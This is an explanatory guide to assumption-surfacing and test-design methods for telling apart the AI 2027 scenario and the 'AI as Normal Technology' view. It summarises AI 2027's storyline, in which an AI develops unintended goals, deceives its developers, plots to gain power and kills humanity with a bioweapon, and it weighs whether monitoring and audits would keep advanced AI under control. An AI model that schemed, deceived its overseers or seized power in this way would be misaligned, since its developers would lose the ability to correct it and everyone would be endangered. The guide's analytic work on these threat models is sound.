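# How to Find Empirical Tests That Tell AI Scenarios Apart Under Deep Uncertainty

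## Scenarios, deep uncertainty and what makes a test discriminating

Anyone who wants to prepare for the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) has to work with contradictory accounts of its future. Two of the most detailed appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems that take over AI research and far surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a technology that spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. The two accounts imply different policies, and nobody has well-founded probabilities for either. A reader who cannot settle the argument can still look for events or measurements that we should expect if one account is right but not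 if the other is.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Waiting for more evidence of every kind is therefore a poor way to resolve such disagreements. The evidence has to be of a kind on which the competing accounts' predictions differ.

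### The two accounts

*AI 2027* is a story in dated instalments about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are unreliable. But OpenBrain concentrates on agents that help with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without the agents. In 2027 the agents automate coding and then research itself. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, AI research goes 4 times as fast with a superhuman coder, 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 times as fast with artificial superintelligence, which arrives by the end of the year. Meanwhile, China steals the company's leading model, and OpenBrain's AI develops goals its developers didn't intend and plots to gain power. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, the US government deploys the AI throughout the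 military and among policymakers, and the AI eventually kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, outside researchers help to build systems whose reasoning people can monitor, and a superintelligence that answers to a small committee brings rapid growth and prosperity. *AI 2027* recommends neither course, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different picture of how technology changes a society. They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption by particular users, and diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy and into everyday work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned whole factories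 around production lines. AI's benefits and harms likewise arise when people deploy it, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect its economic effects to take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They accept that capabilities will probably go on rising indefinitely, but they reject the idea that capability turns into power by itself. They argue that organisations can audit AI systems, monitor them and restrict their access, and that a growing share of human work will consist of doing so. They regard a catastrophe from AI with unintended goals as the most speculative of the risks, and they put more weight on inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy.

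These pictures support opposing policies. If a superintelligence might escape control, there is an obvious case for keeping powerful AI in few hands, since a government can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation. It includes export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. They accept that it appeals to people who expect superintelligence, but they think it does damage, because it concentrates the market and makes many products depend on the same few models. They favour resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Some measures that build resilience, such as open releases, would make a superintelligence harder to contain.

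Much of the policy list makes sense under either account, including early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. For the contested policies, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to proceed cautiously and become better prepared to change course if the trajectory of AI changes. A government that follows this advice needs to know what such a change would look like, preferably while there is still time to act.

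### Risk and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that we cannot. Car insurers deal with risk because they have records of a great many accidents. Poker players do too, because they know what is in the deck and can calculate the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast these two cases with AI. They argue that AI has no class of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so estimates of catastrophic risk rest on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude.

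Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, sharpened the idea for policy analysis. They took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on climate policy, and gave it a definition of their own. Uncertainty is deep, in their sense, if the analysts have no firm knowledge of one or more of these things, or if the people who must decide disagree about them:

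- the right model of how the parts of the system interact
- the probabilities to put on the key unknowns in that model
- the value of the possible outcomes

The dispute about AI meets all of these conditions. On the model, *AI 2027* depends on a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits outside the AI systems set the pace. On the probabilities, the *AI 2027* team publishes estimates and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to. On values, some people treat human extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would rule out all future lives, while others object in principle to a state that restricts freedom because of beliefs that reasonable citizens reject.

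Under deep uncertainty, the usual procedure of settling on a best guess and finding a policy to suit it can fail in two ways. The parties may never agree on the assumptions, so the analysis ends in gridlock, or they may agree and the policy then fails because events depart from the guess. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice based on predictions can also undermine trust. The 2003 book proposes looking instead for strategies that do reasonably well across many futures and adapt as information comes in.

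Deep uncertainty falls short of ignorance. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, place several levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, and someone who cannot assign a probability to a scenario may still know a good deal about what it would be like to live through. Observation may also reduce some of the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with the chance of nuclear war in the next decade, which depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet, and they consider catastrophic misalignment more like the asteroid. If they are right, research can reduce the uncertainty about misalignment.

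### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a course of events that could happen, described with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, usually by a stated date. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains scenarios but no forecast. The office, which advises the UK government, wrote them so that departments could stress-test policies by checking how each policy would fare in several different worlds. It calls the scenarios tools, not predictions, and gives no likelihoods.

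For the original 2023 scenarios, the office picked five factors that seemed both highly important and highly uncertain, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. This gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update uses six factors: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

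| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Use, work and security |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption; job losses in certain sectors; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Significant adoption; considerable job losses; security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt; humans keep a part in most tasks; systems are mostly secure |
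| Transformation Economy | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans drop out of most tasks; widespread job losses; profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth; widespread job losses; AI with unintended goals poses severe risks |

A set of scenarios like this is useful for planning but hard to test. The office warns that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future may mix them or move from one to another, so no observation could establish one and rule out the rest. The uncertainties underlying the scenarios are easier to test, but the right measurement depends on which two scenarios are being compared. A good measure of AI capability would help to tell Take-Off from Slow Burn, but it would not help to tell Slow Burn from Open Frontier, which have the same level of capability and differ in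 adoption and security.

Data can show that the world has moved closer to Take-Off, even though they may never yield an agreed probability for it. The Government Office for Science's statement that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data therefore seems too strong. Taken literally, it would make the search for tests pointless, yet the office itself lists early warning among the uses of its scenarios.

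*AI 2027* is both a scenario and a forecast. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind it, presents it as a best guess and also as one of many possible futures. The year in the title was the team's modal year, the single most likely one, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but readers have often mistaken it for a confident prediction. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, can be later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the chance that 2027 ends without AGI is 70%. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. By January 2026 their medians had moved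 to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is harder to classify because they present it as a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription. They say they are predicting the median outcome. Observations can count against the description and the prediction, but they bear on the prescription only indirectly, through the facts it relies on.

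### What makes a test discriminating

A car will not start, and the driver suspects either a flat battery or an empty tank. The failure to start doesn't help the driver tell which, because either fault would cause it. Among 100 cars, 50 with each fault, all 100 would fail to start, so this car's failure leaves the odds at 50 to 50. The headlights are more informative if they shine brightly on 49 of the 50 cars with an empty tank and on only 1 of the 50 with a flat battery. If the driver then tries the lights and they shine brightly, the car is one of 50, and 49 of those have an empty tank.

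The headlights are a discriminating test, meaning an observation that has clearly different probabilities under the competing explanations. The larger the difference, the better the test discriminates. A dramatic event, or one that fits one scenario perfectly, is worthless as a test if it fits the other scenario just as well. Even a successful test only shows which candidate is better supported. If the starter motor had been broken, the lights would still have worked, and we would have confidently but wrongly blamed the fuel tank.

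The unreliability of AI agents in 2025 did little to distinguish Kokotajlo and colleagues' account from Narayanan and Kapoor's, because it fit both. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast agents that would impress in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice, in a section titled "Stumbling Agents". Narayanan and Kapoor described a gap between capability and reliability that had held back useful agents. A manager who watched an agent bungle a booking that summer learned something about agents, but had almost no more reason to believe one account over the other.

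People nonetheless change their minds on such evidence. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found this strange because their case for slow change never depended on capabilities stalling. By that reasoning, neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

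That advice is sound for a single release, but it holds less well over several years, because *AI 2027* requires rapid capability gains and the normal technology view merely allows them. Long stagnation would therefore count heavily against *AI 2027*, while rapid gains favour it only slightly. Gains so far have been rapid. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time, which rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This increase is large, but it is only modest evidence for *AI 2027* over the normal technology view.

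The two views differ more sharply on how people will use AI than on what it will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow diffusion wherever errors have grave consequences, and they name the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric. If civilian ministries handed consequential decisions to new AI systems within months of their release, that would be much less surprising under *AI 2027* than under the normal technology view. A rush into military use would be weaker evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. *AI 2027* puts its wave of deployment after the automation of research, so the absence of such a wave before that point is little evidence against it. The two sides also disagree about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in their guide that views differ widely even on things people can already observe, such as the speed of diffusion.

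### The steps of the method

Good tests seldom turn up by themselves in the news. The search for them has six steps, in this order:

1. **Extract the assumptions.** Write down what has to be true for each scenario to unfold as its authors describe. *AI 2027* needs AI to speed up AI research many times over. The normal technology view needs outside limits, such as slow institutions and the social cost of experiments on people, to hold even as AI improves.
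2. **Find the disagreements.** Keep the assumptions that one side holds and the other denies, and check that both sides see them that way. When Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to the essay, he treated self-improving AI as a central point of dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that for them it was not one, because better technical design cannot remove the outside limits.
3. **Derive predictions.** Work out what an observer would see under each assumption, and by when.
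4. **Score the tests.** Ask how far apart the predictions lie, which the likelihood ratio expresses as one number, and whether the answer would come in time to change a decision.
5. **Measure.** Choose a quantity that tracks the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, although this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A count of users suggests fast diffusion, and a count of hours suggests the opposite.
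6. **Interpret.** Decide whether a surprising result counts against the scenario itself or only against a supporting assumption, such as a date, that its authors could give up without losing the rest.

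## Extracting the assumptions a scenario depends on

Nobody who writes a scenario can list everything that has to be true for it to happen. *AI 2027* gives dates, computing budgets and growth rates, but a reader can easily miss that the scenario also depends on Taiwan continuing to export advanced chips and the world economy avoiding a deep recession. Managers, military planners and intelligence analysts have developed techniques for finding such assumptions. In most of these techniques, the analyst supposes that an assumption is false and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

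### Importance and certainty

Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST) for companies whose managers disagreed about strategy. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979) set out an early version, which built on earlier proposals by Mason and C. West Churchman that planners should set opposing views against each other. The inputs are a disputed plan and a set of people who see it differently. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* describes five phases:

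1. The organisers form groups of six to eight people. Members of each group should get on well, while the groups should differ from one another as much as possible in knowledge and outlook.
2. Each group meets on its own and lists the assumptions it can find.
3. The group asks of each assumption whether its opposite would make a significant difference, and drops the ones for which the answer is no. It rates the rest for importance and certainty and plots them on a chart.
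4. The groups come together, present their charts and debate the combined list.
5. Everyone tries to agree on a common set of assumptions. Any assumption they can't agree on becomes a subject for further research.

The main output is a ranked list of critical issues, with a note of what people know about each and a plan for finding out more.

Kilmann's *Assumptional Analysis* recommends filling the list in phase 2 by naming everyone with a stake in the conclusion and asking what each would have to want, believe or do for it to be true. For *AI 2027*, the stakeholders would include chip manufacturers, the Chinese government, electricity companies and voters.

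Kilmann's certainty scale runs from 50%, where an assumption is as likely to be false as true, to 100%, where people are sure that it is true or sure that it is false. Kilmann calls the important but uncertain assumptions the critical region. These are the best candidates for tests, because people learn little from testing an assumption when they are already certain and correct about it. The important and certain assumptions are still worth checking, since a group sometimes discovers that one of them is plainly false.

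SAST is weakest where it relies on the groups' own sense of certainty. A confident group may rate a shaky assumption as certain, and Kilmann observes that people who argue strongly for a conclusion often suppress assumptions in the critical region because these would expose the weakness of their case. The last phase can also make tests harder to find, because participants may reword a contentious assumption until everyone accepts it. This helps a company that has to settle on one plan, but it removes the disagreement that a test could have addressed. Anyone looking for tests should therefore keep the separate lists from phase 3.

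### Importance and evidence

David Bland, a consultant to product development teams, adapted this kind of chart for new products. *How to Look Before You Leap* (Bland, 2017) plots each assumption by its importance and by whether the team knows it to be true. *How assumptions mapping can focus your teams on running experiments that matter* (Bland, 2020) uses the labels "have evidence" and "no evidence" instead of "known" and "unknown". Bland made evidence the standard so that the loudest or best-paid person in the room would not decide where an assumption went.

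The team asks what has to be true for a product idea to work, including whether customers want the product, whether the company can deliver it, and whether it will make enough money. It writes each answer as a sentence beginning "We believe that" and places it on the chart. The team then runs experiments on the important assumptions that lack evidence, checks its plans against the important ones that have evidence, and puts off the unimportant ones that are well supported.

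Evidence is a better axis than certainty for the AI dispute, because two camps can be equally certain of opposite things. But the evidence has to bear on the assumption as worded. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% of bar exam takers reveals very little about whether AI can practise law, because the exam overemphasises subject knowledge and underemphasises the skills lawyers need at work. A team that counted the score as evidence for "AI can do a lawyer's job" would put that assumption in the wrong half of the chart.

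The chart also leaves out the cost of testing each assumption. A product team can often test demand with a web page and some advertisements, but nobody can rerun the economy to compare outcomes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Test Your Assumptions* recommends ranking assumptions by severity, probability and the cost of resolving them, which works better for assumptions that are expensive to test.

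### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning to help the US Army write long-range plans as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. An assumption is important if its negation would significantly change those plans. "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" failed this test, because the Army would operate in much the same way without allies. "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" passed, because the Army's concept of operations would be in serious trouble if the weapons did not work. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title renamed important assumptions "load-bearing".

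The planners then look for load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers. The length of the period matters because almost any assumption will fail eventually. *AI 2027* relies on most of its assumptions for less than three years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely on theirs for decades.

Dewar illustrates the rest of the method with a plan to have dinner on a restaurant's patio. The plan depends on good weather, so a forecast of rain is a signpost, a warning that the assumption may fail. Booking a table is a shaping action, which makes an assumption more likely to hold. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action, which prepares for an assumption to fail. Signposts are the most useful of these for testing scenarios, and planners also use them in adaptive plans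 to decide when to change the plan.

Dewar and colleagues advise planners to look for implicit assumptions where a document records a choice. For example, an army that stresses attack over defence probably believes something about the world that makes attack the better option, whereas a promise to have the best possible soldiers reveals little, because no army would aim to have the worst. OpenBrain's focus on AI research in *AI 2027* is also a revealing choice, because it would be a poor strategy unless AI can become good at research early on.

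The RAND team found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit, in the Army's documents and in interviews with the people who had written them. The team published a sample of nine and judged that only the implicit ones among them were arguably important. The sample is small and comes from a single case, but it suggests that it isn't enough to list the assumptions stated in a scenario's text.

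When we apply the method to a plan, we ask whether the plan would change if an assumption failed. A scenario may contain no plan, so we ask instead whether the events it describes could still happen. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues at RAND applied the method to a debate between rival strategies, which is closer to the dispute over AI than a single plan is.

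### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes it as a systematic effort to make explicit, and to question, the assumptions that guide an analyst's interpretation of evidence. In the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), analysts write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it, then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They challenge each premise and keep only those the conclusion needs. In Beebe and Pherson's version, summarised in the IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, analysts also bring in outsiders and sort the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

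The check is simple enough to repeat whenever a group has worked on a problem for a long time. However, the people who reached the conclusion are usually the ones who do most of the work of challenging it. The three categories also ignore importance, so a group can spend as much time on an unsupported assumption that hardly matters as on one that would overturn the conclusion.

### The assumptions of the two standing scenarios

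The table applies these techniques to four central claims from each account. An assumption is rated high in importance if the scenario would fail or change greatly without it. The evidence rating applies to the assumption as worded, and supporters of either account could reasonably dispute some of the ratings.

| Claim | Assumption under it | Importance | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***AI 2027*** | | | |
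| AI triples the pace of progress in algorithms by January 2027, and speeds it up far more later | Faster coding and better ideas speed up research as a whole, even though experiments still take time and computing power | High | Medium: AI completes far longer software tasks than in 2024, but task length does not measure the pace of research |
| AI is nearly as good as top research engineers by early 2027 | Trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores continue, and the scores reflect useful ability | Medium: slower trends would delay the story | Medium: gains have been rapid, but high scores can overstate usefulness |
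| Developers can't check whether their AI has the goals they intended | No reliable check arrives before AI is able to deceive its developers | High for the ending in which AI kills all humans | Medium: training has produced unintended behaviour, but better checks may come in time |
| OpenBrain races on despite warnings | Fear of losing to China outweighs fear of the AI | High for the same ending | Medium: the rivalry is real, but caution could still win |
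| ***AI as Normal Technology*** | | | |
| Economic effects take decades | Firms reorganise around AI no faster than they did around electricity or computers | High | Medium: history fits, but it offers few cases, and AI could help with the reorganising |
| Adoption stays slow where errors are costly | Regulators and markets go on punishing careless deployment | High | Medium: the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo, but social media took a different course |
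| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Human performance is already close to the limit of what is possible | Medium: if it is false, control becomes harder | Low: the case rests mostly on reasoning |
| People stay in control of advanced AI | Audits, limits on access and similar safeguards work on AI far more capable than today's | High | Low to medium: they work on ordinary software, but experience with highly capable AI is short |

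Narayanan and Kapoor also expect automation to take a gradually larger part in AI development, with no single moment at which AI begins to improve itself without limit. The table omits this belief because it fails the negation test. They say that even if it were false, slow diffusion would still delay the economic effects. The corresponding belief in *AI 2027* is in the first row because the scenario depends on it.

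A rating of "medium" often means that an assumption has two parts with very different support. In the first row, there is good evidence that AI can do much of the programming that research requires, but much less evidence that waiting for experiments won't hold the research back. Kokotajlo and colleagues include the time for experiments in their estimates of the speed-up, so those estimates depend on both parts. It is better to split such an assumption before looking for tests, because a test of the well-supported part would probably confirm what both sides already accept.

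### How assumptions depend on one another

Unlike a table, a dependency diagram can show what happens to the rest of a scenario when one assumption fails. Each claim is a box, and arrows connect it to the claims that support it. The important distinction is between claims that need all of their supports and claims that need only one.

*AI 2027* depends mostly on chains in which every step is necessary. AI has to become good at research, the research has to speed up, and the faster research has to produce superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance if the previous ones happen. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

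The case for slow diffusion, by contrast, needs only one of several obstacles to hold. In a given industry, regulation, workers' habits and an organisation's unwritten knowledge might each slow adoption. If each obstacle has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 97%. But the obstacles may not be independent. If a single development, such as AI that can redesign a firm's work by itself, would remove all three at once, the chance is only 70%. The search for tests should therefore include developments that could remove several obstacles together. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety is easier to refute, because a single catastrophic loss of control would be enough.

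Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) contains a well-known diagram of this kind. The diagram connects contested hypotheses, such as whether AI capability will jump suddenly, to the problems and research approaches that depend on them. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project later expanded it and built it in software that can attach probabilities to the boxes. Cottier and Shah left out premises they considered uncontroversial among AI safety researchers. That kept the diagram readable, but some of those premises are controversial outside the field, so the diagram is less useful for a dispute with people like Narayanan and Kapoor.

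Dependency diagrams also have trouble with loops, such as the one between AI and AI research in *AI 2027*. One way around this is to draw separate boxes for each year, so that the AI of 2026 leads to the research of 2026, which leads to the AI of 2027.

General morphological analysis starts from the possible conditions of the world instead of from one scenario's claims. The analyst picks several dimensions, such as the speed of progress or the number of leading developers, and lists a few conditions for each. Each scenario combines one condition from every dimension. Kyle Kilian, who studies AI futures, planned such a grid with 13 dimensions and 43 conditions. If four of the dimensions have four conditions each and the other nine have three, the grid contains 4⁴ × 3⁹, or about 5 million, combinations. That is too many to read, so the analyst instead checks the 852 pairs of conditions from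 different dimensions and discards every combination that contains an inconsistent pair.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* used a smaller grid. Its team cut 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about 10 scenarios. The Government Office for Science built its scenarios in a similar way.

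The method can turn up combinations that nobody had thought of, but analysts can easily build their own assumptions into the grid. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary from person to person, and two of its decisions matter for the dispute between the standing scenarios:

- It ruled out an escalating AI rivalry between the US and China without automated AI research, on the grounds that AI would then be unlikely to become a national security priority. This is a judgement about politics, and it removes 128 of the 512 combinations at a stroke.
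- It dropped rapid uptake of AI from the core questions because uptake seemed to follow mostly from what AI can do, how safe it is and how hard developers compete. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that capability and adoption can move at very different speeds, and a grid without a separate question about adoption can't represent that view.

### Assumptions that nobody writes down

All of these techniques depend on someone thinking of the assumption. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a foresight office in the Canadian government, finds that workshop groups easily produce many assumptions but struggle to identify the ones everything else depends on. A belief that everyone in the room shares doesn't start an argument, so nobody has a reason to mention it. Success can hide assumptions too. Dewar points out that an organisation whose plan is working tends to forget why it expected the plan to work.

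Dewar gives the example of a manufacturing company whose plans appeared to assume that an economic boom would continue. When Dewar's team raised this in late 2000, the head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so.

One response is to treat hidden assumptions as a separate category. The McGuinness Institute's *Worksheet 2* (2021) has users plot each assumption by how openly they acknowledge it and how much damage would follow if it were wrong. This draws attention to assumptions that people rely on but seldom discuss, although someone still has to identify them before they can be plotted.

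Writing down the opposite of each assumption can expose more assumptions. The University of Udine's *Assumption Surfacing* recommends pairing each assumption with a counter-assumption that takes the opposite position on the underlying issue, rather than just denying the assumption. For example, a scenario might assume that firms will reorganise around AI as slowly as they did around electricity. A plain denial would be that they will reorganise faster. A more useful counter-assumption is that AI will do the reorganising, which reveals that the original scenario assumed people would do it.

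Planners can also look for what a document leaves out. Dewar and colleagues argued that the Army was relying on its long-range weapons, and part of their evidence was that the Army's documents didn't discuss what to do if the weapons proved ineffective. Another project's list of factors makes a good checklist for such gaps. The Centre for Future Generations' original list of 25 includes a global economic crisis, a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan, and a public backlash that makes large majorities want AI progress shut down. In *AI 2027*, the US stock market rises 30% in 2026 and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, but AI development continues. The story therefore assumes that opposition stays too weak to stop it.

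Outsiders often notice assumptions that insiders can't see. Dewar suggests showing them the list with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to add whatever seems obvious to them. Dewar reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions came to light this way.

People with a rival view may be even more useful. Kilmann divided 20 specialists in organisational change into three groups by field: human resources, organisational development and organisational design. After a nine-hour workshop, they realised that each field's approach assumed the other two had already done their work. Reading rival scenarios side by side can reveal assumptions in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor's attention to slow institutions shows how much the later part of *AI 2027* relies on a government that deploys AI quickly. The armed forces' large role in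 *AI 2027*, in turn, draws attention to Narayanan and Kapoor's decision to leave military AI out of their analysis.

Planners cannot know that their list of assumptions is complete. Dewar and colleagues accept this and recommend repeating the exercise so that the list grows over time. They would rather planners work hard on the most important assumptions they have found than worry about every one they may have missed.

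### Whether the techniques improve judgement

The evidence for these methods is mostly their developers' own experience. Dewar reports that a typical application of Assumption-Based Planning finds at least one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. This is good evidence that the method finds things planners have overlooked, but it doesn't show that they then make better decisions. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that watching a single plan unfold could not prove a planning method effective without a competing plan for comparison. Kilmann believes that the workshop permanently changed how the specialists thought, but concedes that no scientific results support this.

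Researchers have run controlled tests on other structured techniques for intelligence analysis, with mixed results. Artner and colleagues found only a few relevant studies, none of which fully reproduced the conditions in which analysts work:

- In a study from 2000, structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another.
- In a 2004 experiment, a technique for comparing competing hypotheses made people less inclined to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only if they had no professional background in intelligence.
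- In two experiments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in 2005, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to predict one.

Artner and colleagues also examined a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest, although some of that minority left key assumptions unclear. The comparison doesn't show that the techniques caused the broader range, because analysts may choose them for questions that already have many possible answers.

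None of these studies isolates the effect of listing assumptions. The closest evidence concerns devil's advocates, people whose job is to argue against the group's view. According to academic studies cited by Artner and colleagues, a devil's advocate does not necessarily get a group to re-examine its assumptions, and sometimes leaves the group more confident in the view it already preferred. The group may feel it has answered the objections, even though nobody in the room believed them. This is a reason to get objections to a scenario from people who actually reject it.

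## Finding where the scenarios disagree and what each predicts

Both sides accept some of the assumptions behind a scenario, and measuring those can't favour either side. To find the disputed ones, we can ask people who reject the scenario whether they think each assumption is true. We should also ask whether they would change their view if a disputed assumption turned out to be true, because people often argue about a claim that only one side's view depends on.

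The claim that AI will start improving itself is of this kind. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* team says it expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and calls this the key disagreement. The growth curves in the team's model are very steep in places but have no jumps, so a gradual start is not evidence against *AI 2027*. If the loop never starts, *AI 2027* is wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow economic change can hold whether or not it starts.

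To get a test that could count against either side, we have to ask whether a superintelligence would overcome outside obstacles. The AI Futures Project expects that it would, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, so each side's argument depends on a claim that the other denies.

### From a disputed assumption to a prediction

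A usable prediction consists of a quantity to observe, the value each side expects, and the date by which the two values should differ clearly. In the argument over AI adoption, the two sides left the quantity vague and cited evidence about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replied by citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

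These findings are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor counted the systems that institutions formally adopt, while the AI Futures Project counted people who consult a chatbot, often without asking their employer. A prediction therefore has to state who is adopting AI and for what, and it should concern a group that both sides make claims about. *AI 2027* depends on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so civilian government is a suitable place to look.

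The expected values can be hard to obtain. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could still lead to radically different futures. An analyst has to infer values from their reasoning and should then ask them whether those values are fair. The values in this table are such inferences.

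| Disputed question | What to observe | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor | When the values diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can better AI remove outside limits on its use? | Time from a system's release until civilian government lets it make consequential decisions | Falls to months | Stays at years or decades | After AI automates AI research |
| Must AI practise for years in the real world to learn tasks where errors are costly? | Real-world practice AI needs before it does such a task safely | Falls towards what a person needs, or below | Years of slowly widening trials, as with self-driving cars | Whenever developers take on a new task of this kind |
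| Can AI far outdo trained people at predicting elections? | Accuracy of AI and of trained teams with simple tools on the same questions | AI clearly ahead | No meaningful gap | Over several rounds of elections |

The date matters because the sides agree about much of the path. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar sequence, in which AI becomes good at programming, then at parts of research, and finally works as an autonomous AI developer. Predictions diverged after that point, and university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, since most of the 182 people invited did not take part. But if the pattern is general, most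 measurements of the earlier steps will fit both scenarios.

The public may not see the evidence that could tell the scenarios apart. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed whether companies would release AI that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

### RAND's three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues sort the wider debate about AGI by three cruxes: capability, diffusion and takeoff. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of the larger question. Language models did the primary drafting of their RAND report, while human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised it.

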